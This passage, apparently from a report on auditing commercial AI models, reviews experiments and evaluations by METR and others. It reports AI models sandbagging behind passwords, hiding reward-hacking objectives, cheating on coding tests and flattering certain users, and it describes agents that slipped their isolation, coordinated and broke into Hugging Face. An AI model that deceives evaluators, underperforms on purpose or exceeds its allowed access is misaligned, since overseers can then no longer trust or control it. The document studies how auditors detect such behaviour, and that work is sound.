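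All of these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. Anyone can download Llama, but not Claude or GPT-5. For those models, an outsider can still check a reseller against the vendor's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on sets of mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify a reseller as honest, since the test covers only the questions asked. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies the harder problem of resellers that mix genuine and substitute answers. It uses 16 models from ten families and tries to estimate the share of answers that come from the substitute.

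The hospital buys directly from the vendor, so its best available reference is the vendor's own past service. It could save a few hundred answers on the day of its dosing test and repeat the same prompts every month. If the answers changed significantly, it would run the dosing test again, though it would still have to take the starting version on trust.

### After a finding, less access

Outsiders have recovered only fragments of a much larger system, namely a width, one layer, some books and evidence of substitution, and they relied on outputs that the vendor could withdraw. In 2023, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for customer-supplied text, which are needed to rank canaries by familiarity. Cai and colleagues report that several large vendors removed or restricted logit bias after the two papers on width appeared in 2024. When they surveyed vendors in March 2025, OpenAI returned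 probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, Cohere for one and Anthropic for none.

Some restrictions only make an audit more expensive, but for an auditor on a small budget that has much the same effect as a ban. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that rebuilding one full set of scores from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 25,000 queries if the service returned probabilities and 800,000 if it didn't. They thought OpenAI was relying on that difference.

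When a vendor closes a leak by withholding output probabilities, its customers lose what Cai and colleagues found to be the strongest software test of a model's identity. Responsible disclosure can also limit auditing. Carlini and colleagues made sure that defences were in place before they published, which was right for security, but other auditors learned of the method only after it had stopped working as described. A hospital that wants to monitor its model through output probabilities would therefore need the vendor to agree to keep providing them.

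## Experiments that vary the auditor's access

Before bargaining for output probabilities or deeper access, the hospital would benefit from knowing how much either would improve its audit. Researchers have tried to measure this by running the same audit with different levels of access. They mostly use models in which they have planted a fault, so that they know the right answer.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

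Several later experiments build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model, partly on synthetic documents about reward hacking, to exploit flaws in how its training was scored instead of doing the job well. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of them found the objective. Goyal and colleagues point to the difference in access, since the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only the API.

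Deeper access may well have made the difference, but four teams is a very small sample. If access was irrelevant and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only the API, so even the clearest possible result of this game could not meet the usual 5% standard of significance. The teams also consisted of different people, and their skill may have mattered as much as their access.

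The game cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data either. If the training documents discuss the objective, an auditor might find it with a good text search, without using the weights. A test that separated the two would give one team only the weights and another only the data. The later experiments described here all withhold the training data, so they cannot measure its value. The game also did not penalize excessive suspicion, because it included no problem-free models that a team could wrongly flag.

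### Varying one resource at a time

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditors with probes, which are small neural networks that take in whatever an auditor could obtain and produce a verdict. This let them repeat an audit thousands of times and change one resource at a time. They varied three:

- **Access** starts with the model's output alone, then adds its scores or output probabilities, then its hidden layers. (A model processes its input in a stack of layers, and the hidden layers are the ones between input and output.)
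- **Data** is the number of queries or recorded replies available to the auditor.
- **Compute** is the size of the probe, from about 500 parameters to 200,000.

For each combination, they trained a probe on cases with known answers and tested it on cases not used in training. They ran every combination 64 times to average out random variation.

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, each giving a yes or no answer from five inputs. The probe had to estimate the difference between two groups' rates of yes answers. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but giving the probe access to the whole model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from full access makes sense because the difference between the groups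 can be calculated from the outputs alone.

For the manipulation task, they trained 1,500 similar classifiers and simulated a vendor that cheats during the audit, rather than afterwards as in the theorem of Godinot and colleagues. When the auditor asks about one applicant, the vendor runs the model on a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence, and returns that result.

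Goyal and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With only the yes or no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, the one closest to the input, added another 0.05. The total of roughly 0.69 is useful but far from proof of cheating.

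These figures depend on how carefully the vendor cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the vendor substituted the most similar applicant with the opposite decision. Such applicants are borderline, so their scores were close to zero, and the raw score alone exposed the cheating almost perfectly. A cleverer vendor might also forge the hidden layers, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than flipping an answer but did not test. The probe also judged each answer separately, whereas a human auditor could look for contradictions among many answers from the same vendor.

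### Detecting lies, and the exchange rate

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received simple statements to judge true or false, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. Llama, for instance, identified Bishkek as a city when told to be truthful, and as a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

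The hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes averaged 0.92 with 100 replies and that one layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. They did best, at 0.98, when they had both more replies and access to hidden layers. Enlarging the probe 25-fold added at most 0.035.

An auditor and a vendor could use numbers like these in a negotiation. Goyal and colleagues draw level curves, which connect combinations of resources that give the same audit quality and so show how much of one resource can replace another. On Mistral, an audit using 3,000 replies with output probabilities scored 0.883, and one using 180 replies with one hidden layer scored 0.884. A vendor that refused to share the layer could in principle offer about 17 times as many replies with output probabilities instead.

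| Language model | 3,000 replies with output probabilities | 100 replies with one hidden layer as well | 180 replies with one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

On Gemma, the rate is about 30 replies without the layer to 1 with it. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 replies without the layer did not match 100 with it, so there is no rate within the range tested. This limits the idea's use in a real negotiation, because the rate differs from model to model and measuring it for a closed model requires the access that the vendor and the auditor are arguing about.

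The table may also exaggerate the gap between output probabilities and a hidden layer. The probes received only eight summary figures for the probabilities, such as their average across the words in the reply. A full set of token scores, like those that revealed the width of OpenAI's models, would provide much more information. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared deception probes that use a model's internals with black-box ones and found that using the internals gave a small advantage, which Goyal and colleagues describe as a weak improvement.

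The high scores also depend heavily on the kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a dangerous question. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was picking a wrong letter in a multiple-choice test, the probes did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral, and slightly worse with hidden layers than with output probabilities alone. Training on more replies also tended to lower scores when the probes had access to hidden layers. One plausible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the hidden layers even though the probes never receive its text.

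These probes would be harder to use in a hospital than in the experiments, because a hospital has one model, no confirmed lies about drug doses to train on, and no way of knowing whether the lies it fears resemble those in a public dataset.

### The same five models, audited twice

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) again used human auditors, but set them against a red team. The red team of three or four people prepared five language models. The auditors, a blue team of about the same size, had to work out which models were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test.

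Two of the five models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Each was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the red team had trained to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless the input contained a password. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list of objects, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. The other three models did not sandbag. The red team gave two of them odd behaviors to attract suspicion and padded the third, a small model, to look like a large one.

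In the first phase, the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, change prompts and run probes on the activations, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told the team its first-phase results before the second phase began.

| Model | True nature | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two, with training |
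|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, small model with padding | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

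The team failed more because of how it interpreted its evidence than because of limited access. In the first phase, the probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team did not trust the probes, partly because the double negatives of Baobab and Oak also triggered them. It relied mostly on looking for prompts that raised a model's test scores by a surprising amount. But many prompts, including some irrelevant ones, raised the honest models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'.

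Permission to train the models was more useful. The blue team took one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply across many tests, which revealed that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before it could try that, or train Yew at all. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The method worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it before they measure what a model can do.

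The same people audited the same models with and without the extra access, which avoids one weakness of the experiment by Marks and colleagues. But when they had the extra access, they also had more time and the benefit of their earlier work, so permission to train may not account for the whole change. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. In the practice round, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and trying prompts, and accused no honest models. The red team's effort may therefore have mattered at least as much as the blue team's access.

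### When a look inside helps little

To test more models than human teams could manage, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 70B using either example conversations or documents about the behaviour, and trained the model not to confess using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The agent questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was correct, which is a generous rule. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

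With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them requires access to the model's internals. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. All three helped only when a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for them. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat.

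The white-box tools did worse. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. One tool adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, and cut the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up on these false confessions.

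Some white-box tools did find things that chat missed. One hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version, chat found it in 1 of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can name, raised that to 8 by revealing features about regulation and criticism of government. But prefilling with a batch of prompts found it in 15 of 16.

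These results reflect the agent's skill as well as its access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often misused its tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case the features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test answers. A more capable agent, or a person with experience of these methods, might get more from the same activations. Charnock and colleagues also cite a more favourable result from Che and colleagues (2025), who studied attacks that tamper with a model's internals and found that access to those internals gives more robust red-teaming results than queries alone.

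Hosted services may not allow the three successful tools either. Sheshadri and colleagues class them as black-box because they use only text, but text completion and user sampling require control over the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A service that accepts only ordinary chat messages does not give that control. Offering it would put the vendor's secrets at much less risk than sharing activations would, so an auditor could sensibly request it.

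### The hospital's hidden condition

The hospital's third question was whether a hidden condition changes how the model behaves. The answer depends heavily on whether the model misbehaves until the condition is met or only afterward.

Cedar and Oak misbehaved by default. A hospital testing such a model would see poor dosing advice straight away, but it would have to work out whether the model lacked the ability or was deliberately underperforming. If the vendor sells fine-tuning, the hospital could copy the blue team's method by training a version on one pharmacist's worked answer and repeating the test. A large jump in the score would suggest a hidden ability, though scores also jump for some models that were not underperforming deliberately.

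A model with a backdoor, by contrast, already does well in the test, so further training on good answers would reveal nothing. The hospital would have to find the trigger.

Oak's condition was one that few auditors would think to vary. A model that can use software tools receives a description of them in its input, and Oak performed badly when that description had the usual four-space indentation and well when it had two. In a hospital, the equivalent text might come from the software that connects the model to patient records, and clinicians would never see it, which is a good reason to run the dosing test through the same software that the wards will use. The blue team could read and change every character of the input, including the system prompt, whereas the customer of a hosted model cannot see what the vendor adds.

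A condition that depends on the type of user may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted several behaviours, one of which was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found it through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent used user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, at least on models with the weaker training against confessing. If a hospital's model kept writing messages from one drug company's staff, that would be worth following up.

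Taylor and colleagues tried the same method on their sandbagging models and got nothing useful. The conditions that determined when the models sandbagged were a string of meaningless tokens and the indentation, which a model is perhaps unlikely to write into an imagined user's message. The method seems best suited to conditions that people would mention in conversation.

It is also understandable that the white-box tools missed the favouritism towards Anthropic. Most of them read the model's activations on 50 general questions about its behaviour, and those questions would normally contain no sign of an Anthropic researcher. Activations show how the model processes the input it is given, so an auditor who cannot guess the trigger may see nothing unusual. The training data might contain the trigger in plain text, but none of these experiments gave an auditor the data without the weights.

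### Common ground, and what is missing

Across these experiments, the value of access depends on the question. An auditor measuring how often something happens gains most from collecting more outputs. Internals are more useful when someone has made the outputs look normal, as in the manipulation task, or when the auditor is looking for a kind of lie it has already studied. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues found a level of access that worked reliably against a model trained to resist the audit. On the hardest of the 56 models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

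These studies reach different conclusions about how useful internals are in general, and differences in method could explain much of this. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of what they were looking for, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* had to work out what to look for without a starting hypothesis. Real auditors are usually in the agent's position when they investigate an unknown fault, and closer to that of Goyal and colleagues when they check a specific claim.

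Goyal, Taylor, Sheshadri and their colleagues all worked on open models or small classifiers that they could run themselves, so no vendor limited their queries, put filters in front of the model or replaced it during the audit. Commercial systems are also larger, and their faults may not come from brief, deliberate training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training leaves a compact and fairly readable trace, so an undesirable habit that develops over months of ordinary training could be harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about its own sandbagging might be easier to catch than Cedar, because an auditor who can read its chain-of-thought might find the plan there.

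## Outside evaluations and the insiders who answer questions

In those experiments the researchers decided what each auditor could see, whereas with a commercial model the vendor decides. Published evaluations give some idea of what vendors have given testers and how long testers had to use it. Nobody has run one of them both with and without the vendor's help, so these evaluations don't show how much that help matters. They probably show vendors near their most cooperative, because vendors choose which outsiders to work with. Most of the detailed evaluations come from METR, the non-profit evaluator.

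### The pilots of 2023 and 2024

METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and announced its independence in December 2023. METR's list of evaluations begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, which accepted longer inputs and solved some problems better. The team could not fine-tune any of the versions it received. OpenAI acknowledged that reliably judging the released model's more dangerous abilities would require both the final version and fine-tuning.

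METR later said it had not had enough access for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to call its work on GPT-4 or Claude an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had no right to publish its findings, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible, since an evaluation provides much less assurance than an audit.

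In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, too little time to confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. The models did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated. But small changes to the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Another month of work might have raised the scores a little or a lot, so the published result was only a lower bound on the models' abilities.

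The American and British government institutes tested the full o1 model before its release that December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and a partial assessment at one point in time, and said that judging the model's risks would take many factors they had not covered. (The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

Some of these gaps are hard to avoid. The final version of a model may not exist during testing, and more testing can delay a release. But the vendor could have allowed fine-tuning, and it already knew a good deal of what the testers were trying to infer from scores.

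### The assurance checklist

A model might score too low on a test for dangerous abilities because the vendor trained it to suppress one of them, because the vendor's engineers have tools that get better results, or because the model does some of its reasoning where testers can't read it. The vendor's staff are in a position to know whether any of these is true. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that ruled out problems like these and asked OpenAI to respond to them.

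METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. METR had also used AI to review GPT-5's chain-of-thought. That review found that the model had cheated on many tasks, and it helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review still needed the checklist, because reading a model's reasoning reveals little if the vendor has trained the model to keep its plans out of that reasoning, and an evaluator can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the vendor has done so.

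Readers of the GPT-5 report never saw the exact wording. Lucas Sato, one of its authors, said in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this affected the conclusions. METR was more forthcoming about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that it evaluated in the same way before its release in November 2025. This time METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it, which included the following:

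| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to mislead evaluators | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at hiding its abilities | The abilities METR measured fit the increase in training compute |
| OpenAI's researchers had seen nothing that contradicted METR's results | No known evidence did, and OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
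| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety functions, and people oversaw any security-critical work it did |

METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and was assuming they were true, but it did check for other kinds of error. Its main measure was the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, too small a change to affect the conclusion. That kind of check can catch a badly written task, but it would not reveal whether OpenAI had suppressed an ability.

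On this basis, METR judged that further development over the next six months would pose a low risk from the two threats it studied: AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and AI that survives and spreads outside human control. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, such as one caused by a new algorithm. It also did not assess whether models might sabotage work inside OpenAI, because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the company. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had the right to review and approve the published text.

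### METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic had meanwhile allowed METR to attempt something closer to that missing assessment. The company had argued in its own report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways a model could do this, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of a future model. Much of the argument depended on facts about Anthropic's training and monitoring that no outsider could observe.

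The official review began on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft and the cuts it planned for the public version, and the two sides talked in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic then shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

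METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and briefly explain each answer. The list included that nobody had trained the model to silently lose an ability relevant to the thresholds, that the visible chain-of-thought was the model's real working and not a rewrite or summary, and that no earlier version had been caught deliberately doing badly on a test. It also included that METR's API access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR published these assumptions but could not publish the answers.

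*Written answers.* METR then asked Anthropic for details in five areas. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors for bad behaviour, and what had happened to a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model. It also asked how Anthropic had estimated the increase between models in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better algorithms. The other two requests were about training that might have discouraged the model from expressing bad intentions in its chain-of-thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage.

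Anthropic had called this training pressure negligible on the checklist. When METR asked for details in its fourth request, the company looked again, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts would differ. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers with the relevant knowledge and let METR contact them, or other employees, privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

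Anthropic invited METR to comment publicly on its redactions. They were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one model generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that they protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse, and confirmed that the public version marks each one. Only the redactions about effective compute and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 were material to METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, the public version states that METR received the information in those two.

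Both documents went through several revisions. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version, published on 28 October, listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues in the final version were new, and Anthropic also dealt with others that METR had raised in conversation, so the drop of 11 is not an exact count of the issues resolved. But it does show that the criticism changed the report before the public read it.

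METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it had three significant remaining issues with the reasoning behind that conclusion. It thought the model might hide bad goals without writing them in its chain-of-thought, especially given the training pressure that Anthropic had first called negligible. It also thought the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic claimed. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. That difficulty depends on precautions that only Anthropic knows in full.

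### Working routines with government testers

The government institutes by then worked differently with both companies. Their testers exchanged findings with company engineers for months about safeguards, the filters and monitors around a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The British testers received prototypes of safeguards, "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain-of-thought of the models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards on request, so they could examine one part of the system at a time, and disabled the mechanism that would have banned their accounts.

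Meetings took place roughly once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations in response to what the testers found. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was smaller. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later tested the released product.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Both institutes could test several early versions of the company's classifiers, on models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They also had documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers gave each attempt. From the scores, testers could see how close they had come to getting past the filter, whereas a customer learns only that it blocked a request. The institutes and the company spoke daily during critical phases.

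These are the vendors' own accounts, published on the same day, and neither says much about what the testers were refused. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the collaboration more briefly. Neither company mentions sharing weights, activations or training data. OpenAI also notes that real attackers would not have had the testers' advantages, so a weakness they found may be much harder to find from outside.

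### Whole companies, then an incident

A vendor may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, and an evaluation tied to a release can miss this internal use. In late 2025, METR (2025) therefore planned to assess each company as a whole, using capability tests, real-world evidence, extrapolation and information requested from the company. It planned to combine the results in a public report on the industry. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four companies. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the report documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved.

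An outsider could hardly have found such incidents by querying the models, so any count of them depends on what the companies noticed, recorded and chose to share. METR had already told Anthropic, in its review of the sabotage report, that a claim of "no concerning incidents" would be more convincing if the company put more effort into collecting and documenting such incidents.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation as the only one by outsiders. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

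METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had a narrow scope. The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators were not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or how far the break-in had gone.

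About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the agents with one thing changed, which would have been the most direct way to explain their behaviour. They worked from records instead, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and several times received it. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with them in some depth.

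Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered the other 5% of the agents. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The investigation would have been impossible in six days without the model, but using it meant relying on another of the vendor's products to read much of the evidence.

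OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its staff were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

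### What a liaison does

In all the later cases, someone inside the vendor did work that the tester could not have done alone. This work may be one person's job or be spread over several teams. The simplest part is finding the right document or colleague. A tester can ask for a safety report it has heard of, but METR might never have known to ask for a critique that Anthropic's staff had written for internal use. For the hospital group, whose usual contact is a sales manager, the equivalent would be reaching the engineer who knows which datasets went into the model.

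A liaison also gets the tester the right version of the model, with suitable settings. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's safeguards at first interfered with METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts full of hacking. OpenAI then gave METR access without the cyber classifiers and raised its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR used about $400,000 of free credits. A tester with an ordinary account and the same six days would have had little chance of getting through the material.

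Insiders can often explain results that puzzle an outsider. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR worked out a way to reconstruct them. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could check its method, which mattered because the whole sequence of events depended on those times. Insiders' explanations can also lead an outsider to drop a test. METR considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaviour, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers it concluded that the behaviours were too different from those the monitors were designed to detect. That advice may well have been right, but METR's final recommendations still included testing the monitors against models with known faults or incidents that people had identified.

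The liaison's other two tasks, attesting to facts and clearing the text for publication, put more strain on a tester's independence. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. Both sides informally understood that Anthropic was checking for confidential details, not approving METR's conclusions. OpenAI's rights were broader. A vendor that can withhold both answers and permission to publish has considerable influence, even if its staff are helpful and never misuse it. A tester would therefore be wise to agree on publication terms in writing before it sees anything.

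### What an attestation is worth

Anthropic's changed answer about training pressure is the best evidence in these cases of how an attestation can go wrong. Whoever filled in the checklist apparently believed the answer, and the company corrected it after looking more closely. Nothing METR published suggests that the company meant to mislead. A tester who looked only for signs of bad faith might have missed the error.

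The value of an attestation depends on how likely the vendor would be to make the same statement if it were false. Suppose the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the vendor did not train on its patient records, and the vendor then gives an assurance that it did not. Let f be the chance that the vendor would give this assurance even if the records were in the training data. If it would certainly give it when the statement is true, then by Bayes' rule

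probability that the statement is true = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × f)

If nobody has searched the training data and the sales manager gives every customer the same answer, f is close to 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If a competent search would have found the records nine times out of ten, and the vendor would have admitted it, f is 0.1 and the probability rises to about 98%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the hospital should ask how the vendor knows. The same answer from a second employee adds evidence only if that person has searched separately or has some other source of knowledge.

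METR's checks on Anthropic addressed both whether the company was answering honestly and whether it knew the answers. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the checklist answers, so that people who knew better could spot a false one. The interviews were also meant to catch false answers, but one interview is very little evidence, and people who volunteer may differ from those who keep quiet. Asking for details helped more, because the company had to check its records before it could answer.

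Sometimes a tester can check an attestation directly. OpenAI used a simple search to find agents that had used the main message board, and gave METR their transcripts. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to an action in the transcripts. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR saw no sign of redaction, but this is weaker support because a careful redaction might not leave any. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute.

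Wording also limits an attestation. "No known evidence" of a problem means that people at the company have not noticed any, which can be true because nobody looked. "No direct training pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure. If the vendor assures the hospital that it does not train on customer data, that assurance does not cover discharge letters that reached the vendor through a contractor or a leak. An assurance about one version of the model also does not cover the next. The hospital would do better with a dated statement that names the model version, the datasets searched, the search method and the person responsible, plus a promise to tell the hospital if the answer changes.

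### How much access, and for how long

METR and the institutes negotiated their terms one case at a time, and a tester without their reputation might get much less. Charnock and colleagues want a common vocabulary for such negotiations. They describe access to the model, information about it and time for the evaluation separately, then combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
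|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or when a release depends on the result |

They match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not specify what access testers should get. They say the levels describe kinds of access and may need to change over time. White-box access might also be suitable at lower stakes if privacy-preserving tools allowed it without exposing the weights.

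The levels group model access and information together, but in practice evaluators don't always get both to the same degree. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, it had internal documents and written answers that belong near the top of the information scale, while the only model access it describes is an API with the raw chain-of-thought. This suited the job, because METR was checking an argument.

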